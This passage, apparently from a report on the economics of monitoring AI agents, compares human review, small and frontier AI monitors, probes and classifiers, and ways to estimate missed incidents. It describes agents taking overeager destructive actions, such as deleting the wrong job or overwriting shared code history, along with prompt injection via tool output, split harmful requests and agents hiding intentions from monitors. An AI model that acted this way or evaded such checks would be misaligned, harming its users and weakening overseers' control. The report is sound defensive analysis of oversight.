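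Careful review is expensive per item but can be worth it where incidents are common or very costly. Suppose one in 100 changes to a company's live systems would cause an incident. If a skilled reviewer spends 10.8 minutes on every change and catches 57% of the bad ones, each catch costs about $1,900. The incident rate is invented and the catch rate comes from a handful of programmers, but $1,900 is a reasonable price for preventing an outage. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

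People also know things that a monitor can't easily find out. One of Anthropic's users told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user could have recognized the wrong job at a glance. Anthropic's testers had no jobs of their own, so they couldn't use this advantage in the study.

Human reviewers also seem to give more useful comments on code. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 56.5% of the changes that human reviewers suggested but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers, though some of that gap may be because a machine is easier to ignore than a colleague. Human reviews also take work, since people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code.

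Finally, an organization may need a person who is accountable for the result. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how people review AI-written code, describes open-source projects that allow AI contributions but require contributors to disclose them, keep a human involved and accept accountability. It also cites research finding that many agent-written changes get no human review. Accountability is a good reason to give one person a few decisions and enough time to make them, but it doesn't justify keeping a prompt that people approve without reading, because whoever approved the action gets blamed for an incident they had little chance of catching.

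## The price of monitoring by weaker and frontier models

At $60 an hour, the five seconds a person spends on an approval prompt cost about 8 cents. An AI monitor that reads the agent's whole record before each judgment costs about half a cent per action with a small model and 6 cents with a frontier model, under the assumptions below. Checking one long task with the same frontier model can cost 80 cents or $80 depending on how the monitor reads the record, so the reading method can affect cost even more than the choice of model.

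Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and the tokens a model writes (output) cost more than those it reads (input). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on general sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The small Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for high-volume work such as classification, cost $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra as Anthropic did for Fable, and a separate OpenAI price list gave the small GPT-6 Luna the same basic rates as Haiku.

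### Reading the record once or a hundred times

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and each one adds 2,000 tokens of commands and results to the record. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every action reads 2,000 tokens the first time, 4,000 the second and 200,000 the last. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. A monitor that reads the record once at the end reads only 200,000.

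Longer tasks widen the gap. If the agent took 200 actions, a single reading would use twice as many tokens, but rereading would use about four times as many.

The table shows the cost of monitoring the 100-action task at Anthropic's list prices. The figures exclude the monitor's own instructions and use assumed lengths for the written reasoning.

| How the monitor reads one task | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
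|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, no caching | $4.03 | $20.20 | $80.80 |
| After every action, with caching | $0.47 | $1.49 | $3.98 |
| The same, plus 500 tokens of reasoning per action | $0.55 | $1.99 | $5.98 |
| Once at the end | $0.10 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Once at the end, in a batch | $0.05 | $0.20 | $0.80 |

Haiku costs more than its basic price in this example because half of the rereadings have prompts over 100,000 tokens, and Anthropic charges five times as much for every token once a prompt exceeds that length.

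With caching, the provider stores text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to process it again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price on Haiku and a fortieth on Fable. Of the 10.1 million tokens in the example, 200,000 are new and 9.9 million are repeats. On Fable, the new tokens cost $2.00 and the repeats $1.98. Because the discount is larger on Fable, caching narrows the price gap between the two models from about 20-fold to about 8-fold.

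These savings depend on the agent's pace. If it spends ten minutes running tests, the stored copy expires and the monitor has to process the whole record again, which costs nearly $2 on Fable toward the end of the task. Storing the text for an hour prevents most of these expirations but adds $1.20 to the cost of the task.

Anthropic halves its prices for batched requests, which suit customers who can wait for the answers. OpenAI discounts some models by 30% if it can take up to two hours to finish a request, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. These delays are acceptable when reviewing finished work, but not when a monitor has to approve a command before it runs. Anthropic also charges double for a fast mode in which Fable generates text up to 2.5 times as fast.

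Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for this text at the output price, as eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) notes. A one-word verdict costs almost nothing. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning after each of 100 actions costs $2 on Fable, a third of the total, and less than 8 cents on Haiku.

Some monitors also repeat each judgment and average the answers to steady the score. Pramod and colleagues took five answers per judgment from the models they ran on their own machines. Taking five from Fable would raise the cost of reasoning from $2 to $10 per task.

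### Whether rereading is worth the money

A cheaper option is to show the monitor only the newest action, so that it reads each token once. This would cost $1.60 on Fable and 2 cents on Haiku. Pramod and colleagues measured how much this lowers recall, using a mid-sized open model, Gemma 4 26B, at a false positive rate of up to 10%. In one set of transcripts, a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The monitor caught 78% of these requests when it was given only the current message and 94% when it was given everything up to that point. In the other set, a tool's output contained hidden instructions, and the earlier context raised recall from 82% to almost 100%.

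Rereading is therefore worth paying for if incidents build up over many steps. With caching, it adds 45 cents per task on Haiku and $2.38 on Fable.

The main reason to check after every action is to stop the agent in time, and the monitors were less good at that. In the split-request transcripts, the monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alert between the first harmful step and the completion of the harm in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of the other first alerts came too early, often over preparatory steps that did no direct harm. With most of the models tested, monitors of this kind also flagged 28% to 48% of the agents that had refused a harmful request. A company that paused an agent at every alert would lose working time to both kinds of mistake.

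### Probes

The cheapest monitors are probes, which use a model's activations instead of reading the record. Activations are the thousands of numbers a model computes for each token as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results to get a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is this multiplication and addition.

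In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even the small Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion to read one token, over 20,000 times as many. If price were proportional to computation and the small model cost 10 cents per million tokens, a probe could check a billion tokens for about half a cent.

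Scoring every token creates a chance of a false alarm at each one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single outlying score can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

*GateWatch* (2026) argues that a company may need many probes, one for each kind of misbehavior, and that the weights of ordinary probes then become a real expense. It proposes more compact probes and tests 1,000 of them together. It also notes that ordinary probes are hard to interpret. This raises labor costs, because a triage worker who receives only a score has to search the record for the problem, whereas a language model can point to the suspicious command.

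High test scores are a poor guide to how useful a probe's alerts will be. Researchers often report the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a probe can score 0.998 on this measure without identifying malicious content. It may have learned another difference between the two sets of examples, such as style. The paper lists updates to the monitored model as a separate problem, because a probe can become less accurate when the model's activations change. The fixed costs should therefore include retraining.

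Also, only whoever runs the model can run probes on it. A company that rents its agents from Anthropic or OpenAI sees the text but not the activations, so it has to rely on probes that the provider runs.

### The cost record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They check conversations rather than agent actions, but Anthropic has published their costs over two versions, which few companies do for any monitor. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and the January 2026 version adds about 1%. A company that spends $1 million a month running models would pay an extra $237,000 a month for the first version and about $10,000 for the second.

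The new version is cheaper partly because a probe decides which conversations a language model has to read, and partly because of newer models and better engineering. Cunningham and colleagues replaced one classifier with an updated one and cut its computing cost to a third. A company that compared monitors a year ago should probably do so again.

Anthropic also reports that wrongful refusals fell from 0.38% of harmless queries to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran a system of the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the drop therefore probably came from something other than the new design, perhaps a different threshold for refusing.

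These figures show that a company can examine all of its traffic for about 1% of its computing bill. They don't give a cost per catch, which would require the number of genuine weapons requests that the classifiers stopped.

### Claude Code's classifier

As of March 2026, the classifier behind auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model. Most actions skip the classifier because they are file searches, which change nothing, or project edits, which are easy to undo. It checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files outside the project, and attempts to launch further agents.

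The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of commands, because a web page or file might contain text meant to mislead a model.

Reading only the user's messages and the commands also makes the classifier cheaper. Assuming these make up a tenth of the record, checking all 100 actions of the example task would cost about 15 cents on Sonnet 5.5 with caching, rather than $1.49. When Anthropic put the explanations and results back in, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

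The model first checks each action quickly, answering yes or no without reasoning and leaning toward blocking. If it decides to block, it rereads the same text and reasons before making a final decision.

| | Fast check alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

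The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of these figures for a company worried about its own agents, but it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because its cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

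Giving the classifier better information helped more. After Apollo Research's first round of synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work. Anthropic reports that, on new attacks it had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across both rounds, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and a company could easily pay several times as much for a stronger model and gain less.

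OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex, filters actions more strictly before a model reviews them. The agent works inside a sandbox, and a second model reviews only the actions that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Only 720 of them went to the second model, so the sandbox removed 93% of the review calls. The second model refused seven actions. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user.

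OpenAI's reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Claude Code's classifier caught 83%, but Anthropic tested it on real cases, so the two figures don't show which monitor is better. OpenAI measured false alarms against actions that users had approved, which is a weak standard if many users approve without reading.

### What the frontier price buys

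Companies and researchers have published little about how much more a frontier monitor catches than a weaker one. Trębacz and colleagues write that more powerful models are better at recognizing risk and at working out what the user wanted. Claude Code's classifier failed at the second task in most of its misses. But Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for the improvement, and they chose a low reasoning setting for their own product.

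*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) considered five models as monitors but left out Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro because they were too expensive. It found no significant difference between the other three, GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result suggests that a company can choose among similar models by price, but it doesn't show whether the more expensive models are worth the money.

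*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) likewise focuses on models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Models that missed less misbehavior often raised more false alarms, so part of their apparent advantage in recall may just come from flagging more often. The benchmark also includes two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the one that reasons before answering missed markedly less than the one that doesn't.

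Extra reasoning may therefore cost less than a bigger model. Haiku could write 5,000 tokens of reasoning after each of the 100 actions for 75 cents, while 500 tokens per action on Fable cost $2. Ten times as much reasoning may not make up for a weaker model, though, and it probably doesn't when the model lacks the knowledge to recognize a problem.

In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, Gemma, a cheaper model, caught 94% of one kind of misuse and almost 100% of the other, so even a perfect monitor could add at most six percentage points. Gemma also wrote the transcripts, which may have made them easier for it to judge. A stronger model might show a larger advantage on harder cases, or at a false positive rate well below 10%, where a company would have to operate.

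### Paid code review

AI code review is the only kind of frontier monitoring with both a published price and published results. In Anthropic's paid service, several agents examine each proposed code change, check one another's findings and report likely bugs. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, still listed that price in October 2026. According to the same documentation, a customer who wants a new review after every revision pays for each one, so five revisions could cost about $100.

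On Anthropic's own code, changes of more than 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings, and changes of under 50 lines averaged 0.5. If a large review costs $25 and a small one $15, each finding costs about $3.30 in a large change and $30 in a small one. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this measure tends to overstate accuracy because an engineer who thinks a comment is useless can ignore it without marking it incorrect.

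OpenAI uses a stricter measure for its own reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. If programmers accepted the same share of findings from Anthropic's service, each accepted finding would cost about $6 in a large code change and $57 in a small one.

Those are low prices, but the service mostly finds ordinary bugs, which are far more common than incidents. Suppose one change in 100 would cause an incident, as in the earlier example of a skilled human reviewer. At $20 per review, an AI reviewer that caught every incident would cost $2,000 per catch, compared with about $1,900 for the human. With benefits and payroll taxes included, the human reviewer costs $89 an hour, or about $2,800 per catch, and the AI service would be cheaper if its recall exceeded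 71%. Anthropic hasn't published its recall for incidents. A buyer would also get the ordinary bugs fixed for the same money, which may be enough to justify the price.

At Anthropic, 16% of code changes received substantive comments before the service was introduced, and 54% did afterward. Because this compares the service with busy colleagues who often skimmed, it doesn't show what the expensive design adds over a cheaper model.

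OpenAI varied how many tokens the reviewer could use on a set of known bugs. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the agent had used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs. Using more tokens mostly reduced false alarms. However, an earlier AI reviewer had found these bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test could not measure whether the reviewer found any others.

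OpenAI also found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines. Claude Code's classifier also improved with access to the right information, without a change of model.

### Weaker or frontier

A weaker monitor costs less than a frontier model, and a company may also trust it more, because a model that can't carry out a complicated plan is less likely to be hiding one and may have years of use behind it. But a weaker monitor can approve actions it doesn't understand. For example, it may recognize a command that deletes a database but miss a subtle change to a login system that lets strangers in.

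A frontier monitor should interpret more of the agent's actions correctly than a weaker one. But if it is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, it may make the same mistakes. For example, if the agent treats "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, a monitor running the same model could well approve the overwrite.

OpenAI's code reviewer offers some evidence that a model shares blind spots with a reviewer built on it, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. At every budget tested, the reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by the model. Its performance also fell faster on the model's code when OpenAI reduced the budget. Code authors acted on 46% of its comments on code from the cloud version of Codex and 53% of its comments on human code. Shared blind spots would explain these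 gaps, but so would bugs that are harder to find in AI-written code. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both and sees no sign that oversight is getting weaker.

AI control research studies how to use models safely even if they might be working against their operators. It has generally found that weaker trusted models are useful monitors, but that they become less reliable as the gap in capability between them and the agents they watch grows.

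How much trust should matter in choosing a monitor depends on what the company expects to go wrong. If most incidents come from overeager agents, as they do in Anthropic's log, the monitor mainly needs to understand the task and the user's wishes, and a frontier model is the better choice if the company can afford it. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. A company that worries about such agents has more reason to use a monitor unrelated to them. The cheapest model from the same provider may not be independent enough, since it could share training data and methods with the expensive one.

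### The cost per catch of a small and a frontier monitor

A simpler version of the earlier formula for cost per catch shows how much more a dearer monitor has to catch. When incidents are rare, and leaving out fixed costs, the cost per catch is close to

(*c* + *tf*)/(*pr*) + *t*

with the same symbols as before (*p* is the incident rate and *r* the recall). Each action costs *c* to examine and, at a false positive rate of *f* and a triage price of *t*, an average of *tf* in false alarms. Two monitors with the same triage price therefore have the same cost per catch when

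*r*₂/*r*₁ = (*c*₂ + *tf*₂)/(*c*₁ + *tf*₁)

The incident rate cancels out. It changes the price of a catch but hardly affects which monitor is cheaper.

The table applies this to a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is an incident. The examination costs use the list prices above for Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, with caching and 500 tokens of reasoning after every action. The $10 for triage, the error rates and the recall figures are assumptions. The frontier monitor raises as many false alarms as the small one in the third column and half as many in the fourth.

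| | Small monitor | Frontier, same false alarms | Frontier, half the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Examination | $5,470 | $59,800 | $59,800 |
| Triage | $100,590 | $100,790 | $50,795 |
| Incidents caught | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| **Cost per catch** | **$1,768** | **$2,007** | **$1,382** |
| Recall needed to match the small monitor | n/a | 91% | 62.5% |
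| Extra recall needed (percentage points) | n/a | 31 | 2.5 |

If the frontier monitor raises as many false alarms as the small one, it has to catch 91% of incidents to break even. If it raises half as many, it needs only 2.5 percentage points of extra recall. At a false positive rate of about 0.46%, it would break even without catching any more incidents than the small one. OpenAI's finding that a larger review budget mostly reduces false alarms is therefore more favorable to frontier monitors than it first appears.

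Reading each task only once, in a batch, also cuts the frontier monitor's examination cost from $59,800 to $8,400, assuming 2,000 tokens of reasoning per task, and the small monitor's to $525. If both still flagged the same actions as before, the frontier monitor would need less than five percentage points of extra recall to justify its higher cost, even with as many false alarms as the small one. However, the company would find incidents only after the task had finished.

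The comparison also depends on what happens after an alert. If each alert takes an investigator an hour and costs $60, a frontier monitor that reads after every action and raises as many false alarms as the small one needs only about five more percentage points of recall to match the small one's cost per catch. But if a false alarm just makes the agent retry, at the five cents assumed earlier, the frontier monitor would have to catch ten times as many incidents as the small one. That is impossible when the small one already catches 60%, so the small monitor has the lower cost per catch for routine blocking, although it misses the other 40% of incidents.

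## Estimating how many incidents were missed

The recall figures of 60% for the small monitor and 80% for the frontier monitor were assumptions. A real company can't look up its monitor's recall, because it knows only about the incidents that the monitor caught or that somebody reported. If it ranks monitors by cost per catch alone, one that catches only the obvious incidents can rank first. The $120 keyword filter would have done so while missing 90 out of 100 incidents.

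When Facebook began publishing figures on hate speech, its software had found only 23.6% of what the company removed, and people had found the rest. By 2021 the software's share was over 97%. That figure doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out posts that neither the software nor any person noticed. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, its most important metric.

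A company that runs agents can estimate how many incidents it missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged work, planting imitation incidents, or comparing what two monitors caught. In practice, all three methods tend to make a monitor look better than it is.

### Reviewing a random sample

According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company draws samples of views on Facebook and Instagram, and reviewers label the content in each sample as violating or not. Two people may label the same sample, with a third to break ties. Meta samples views rather than posts because some posts reach far more people than others. It publishes the result as a range with 95% confidence. In the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

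With purely random sampling, a range that narrow would take more than a million labels. Meta needs fewer because it samples more heavily where violations are more common. For example, it would sample Groups more heavily than the main feed if violations were more common there. For the rarest violations, its samples contain too few cases to estimate a range, so it publishes only an upper limit.

Agent incidents are usually in that rare category, and a company may well review thousands of unflagged actions and find nothing. It can still calculate an upper limit. Let *u* be the share of unflagged actions that are incidents. The chance that *n* random reviews all turn out harmless is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *u* at which this chance falls to 5%:

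(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *u*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *u*, ln(1 − *u*) is almost exactly −*u*, so *u* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above about 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

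Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that the 3 in 3/*n* comes from a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval would use 3.7 instead. They also warn against treating 3 as a limit on the number of future events. If the true rate were 3/*n*, there would be more than three incidents in the next *n* reviews about a third of the time.

To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged actions are incidents, a company needs to review 30,000 of them and find no incidents. At $60 an hour and one minute per action, the reviews cost $30,000. They cost $324,000 if each takes 10.8 minutes, the time programmers spent when they caught a hidden error in agent-written code.

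Even that may not be enough to learn much about recall. The company whose agents perform a million actions a month has 100 incidents, and its monitor catches 90. The other 10 are among about 990,000 unflagged actions. A random sample of 30,000 would contain none of them about three times out of four. The rule of three would then allow up to 99 missed incidents, so the company would know only that its recall is above 48%. To show that recall is above 80%, it would have to review about 132,000 actions without finding an incident. At a dollar each, those reviews would cost more than the monthly monitoring bill of $122,890. A sample that large would also probably contain at least one missed incident, and finding one raises the 3 in the rule to 4.7.

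The company could spread the reviews over a year, but only if neither the agents nor the monitor changed much in that time. They probably would change, because new models arrive every few months.

### Cheaper labels and better-aimed samples

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels sampled content. This costs about 95% less than human review and is nearly as accurate. People still check a random subset of the model's labels. Pinterest can now label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for one policy, whereas human reviewers completed one study every month or quarter.

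The system also samples risky-looking items more often and corrects for this by giving them less weight in the estimate. An item ten times as likely as others to be sampled counts for a tenth as much. In three policy areas, sampling this way raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold for the same number of labels.

Focusing reviews on risky-looking actions helps less when the company wants an upper limit on missed incidents. Suppose the riskiest-looking 5% of the 990,000 unflagged actions contain 8 of the 10 missed incidents. If the company spends 20,000 of its 30,000 reviews there, it should find about three of them, whereas 30,000 randomly chosen reviews would find 0.3 on average. But it has only 10,000 reviews left for the other 940,500 actions. If those reviews find nothing, the upper limit from the rule of three is still 282 missed incidents among those actions. Targeted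 sampling gives a better estimate and real examples to learn from, but a weaker guarantee about incidents that look harmless.

Both kinds of sampling depend on how accurately the person or model labels the sample. If reviewers recognize only half of the incidents they see, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. Few people would stay alert through 30,000 harmless actions, so the true limit could easily be several times the calculated one.

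Reviewers who see incidents where there are none cause the opposite error. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − *g*) / (*s* − *g*)

where *s* is the share of real violations that the labeler recognizes and *g* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly labels as violations. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is an incident, *s* is 90% and *g* is 0.1%. The measured rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and 10 of those 11 are mistakes. The correction recovers the true rate, but only if the company knows *g* almost exactly. If it believed *g* was 0.12%, the formula would give a negative number of incidents. For rare incidents it is safer to have a second person check every find, which costs little because there are so few.

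Changes in labeling can also look like changes in behavior. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to new reviewer training and review procedures. The two ranges don't overlap, but confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not for changes in how reviewers apply the labels.

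### Planting incidents

Planting incidents avoids the rarity problem because the company knows exactly how many there are. If a monitor flags 360 of 400 planted incidents, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%. If an engineer at $89 an hour takes half an hour to build each incident, and triaging each of the 360 alerts costs $10, the test costs about $21,400. That is less than the cost of the 30,000 quick reviews, which only narrowed recall to somewhere above 48%.

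A tester can build a planted case by replacing one action in the record of a harmless task with a harmful one, or by copying a past incident into a new setting. The monitor should receive the case mixed in with ordinary work, and no harmful action may actually run. The tester also needs a private list of the planted cases so that nobody responds to a fake emergency and the cases aren't counted as real catches.

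Airports have done this for decades through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to radar monitors and industrial inspectors in the 1960s. Airports typically insert these images into 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted image. The American equipment described in Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) also recorded each screener's responses.

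Projected images also make threats less rare for screeners, which should help them stay attentive. Planting incidents might do the same for users who approve agent actions. Because of this effect, recall measured with planted incidents may apply only while the planting continues.

Airports can check the method because auditors also try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared screeners' results on 1.2 million projected images and 1,184 of these covert tests at a European airport. Screeners who did well on projected images were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners overall found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the projected ones, which rose to around 90% over four years.

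If an agent monitor had the same gap, a company that trusted the 90% figure would underestimate its cost per catch by about 12%, which is tolerable. But it would expect 10 misses in every 100 incidents when there were 21. Planted incidents are therefore better for comparing monitors, or for tracking one monitor over time, than for estimating how many incidents a monitor missed.

It isn't clear why the projected threats were easier. Some look fake because, for example, a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 such images, with and without the threat. About one image in six had this odd alignment. They estimated that without it the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.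 That increase is probably too small to explain most of the gap in the other study. Screeners may also have learned to recognize images they had seen before, and the auditors' items may have been harder to spot.

Planted agent incidents can contain flaws that give them away. If a tester inserts a command that deletes a folder but the agent still uses the folder two steps later, a monitor could flag the contradiction rather than the dangerous command. A company can test for this by planting harmless edits made in the same way. If the monitor flags those too, it is reacting to the editing. Some airport systems similarly insert whole images of harmless bags to measure false alarms.

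For AI monitors, there is only weak evidence that planted incidents are easier to catch than real ones. Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks but 17% of real overeager actions. The synthetic cases may have been easier, but the gap could also reflect the difference between data leaks and overeager actions. Planted incidents can also be harder than real ones. Apollo Research designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating the 7% miss rate on them as the rate in real traffic.

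A more basic limitation is that testers can plant only the kinds of incident they have thought of. A tester who had never imagined an agent sending the police a false murder tip would not have planted one. A modest random sample is still worth paying for because it can reveal kinds of incident the testers did not think of.

### Capture-recapture

At batch prices, Claude Fable 5.2 could reread all one million of the company's monthly actions for about $8,400. With two monitors covering the same work, the company can use a method from wildlife biology to estimate how many incidents both missed.

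Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go. Later they catch a second group and count the marks. If a fifth of the second group has marks, the first group was probably about a fifth of the whole population. In symbols, if the first group has *n*₁ animals, the second has *n*₂ and *m* animals are in both, the population is about

*n*₁*n*₂/*m*

For agents, the two groups are the confirmed catches of two monitors working independently. The calculation costs nothing, but triaging false alerts from a second monitor with a 1% false positive rate could add nearly $100,000 a month, at $10 per alert. Someone also has to work out which incidents both monitors caught.

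In one study, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 testers a single dangerous command. Because the true number of incidents is known, the study offers a rare chance to test the method.

| | People caught it | People missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

In real use, a company would not know that 110 dangerous commands got past both people and the classifier, so it would not know the true total. It would estimate the total as 143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978. Since people and the classifier together caught 943, it would conclude that only about 35 got past both. It would also estimate the classifier's recall at 937/978, or 96%, when the true recall was 89%.

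The formula fails here because people and the classifier tended to catch the same commands. The classifier caught 96% of the commands that people caught but only 88% of those that people missed, a gap too large to be due to chance. Presumably some commands were more obviously dangerous than others to both.

A confidence interval would not have shown the company that its estimate of 35 commands missed by both was too low. The estimate depends mostly on the 6 commands that only people caught, and chance alone could plausibly have made that number anything from 2 to 13. Allowing for this gives a range of about 13 to 76 missed commands, which still excludes the true number, 110.

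*On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that public health lists often overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. Death certificates and hospital records, for example, both tend to include the more severe cases of a disease. The estimate will be too high if one monitor specializes in data leaks and the other in deletions, because they will rarely catch the same incident.

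Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show that the data alone can't determine how many cases every list missed. They recommend assuming a range for how strongly the lists are related and reporting the resulting range of totals. They measure the relation between two lists by the odds ratio, which for two monitors is

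(caught by both × missed by both) / (caught only by the first × caught only by the second)

The odds ratio equals 1 if the monitors are independent, and was about 3.1 in Anthropic's test. A company that assumed a value between 1 and 5 would estimate that both monitors missed between 35 and 175 commands, and that the classifier's recall was between 84% and 96%. These ranges are wide, but they contain the true values. The company could choose sensible limits by testing both monitors on planted incidents and calculating the odds ratio, though planted incidents may be easier for both to catch than real ones.

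Using more monitors can also improve the estimate. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method on software requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected separately. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or more, the versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Four AI monitors are affordable, at least before triage, but if they all run on related models, they may miss the same incidents and so be equivalent to fewer than four separate inspectors.

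The method is least reliable when the second group of catches is whatever people happened to notice. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged on their own. The formula therefore gives the monitor a recall of 100%, however many incidents the monitor and the employees both missed.

### From small samples to a range of costs

Real incidents make the best test cases, but there are seldom many of them. The 95% interval for the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier runs from 9% to 30% because the test had only 52 real cases. The interval contains every true miss rate *q* for which the observed 17.3% lies within 1.96 standard errors of *q*:

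|0.173 − *q*| ≤ 1.96 √(*q*(1 − *q*)/52)

Recall on actions of this kind could therefore be from 70% to 91%. Narrowing that range to plus or minus three percentage points would require about 600 cases.

Suppose the company with a million monthly actions wants to forecast the cost of a monitor with this recall, keeping its other costs and error rates the same. With 100 incidents a month, each catch would cost about $1,480 if recall is 83%, $1,750 if it is 70% and $1,350 if it is 91%. Uncertainty about the number of incidents affects the forecast more. If there could be anywhere from 50 to 200 incidents, and recall could be anywhere from 70% to 91%, the cost per catch could range from about $680 to $3,500.

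Once the month is over, the company can divide its bill by the number of confirmed catches without estimating recall. The number of incidents it missed is still uncertain. If it confirmed 90 catches, recall of 70% to 91% would mean it missed between about 9 and 38 incidents.

Small tests also make it hard to choose between monitors. The table compares the earlier small and frontier monitors with equal false alarm rates, assuming their recall of 60% and 80% came from tests on either 52 or 1,000 cases.

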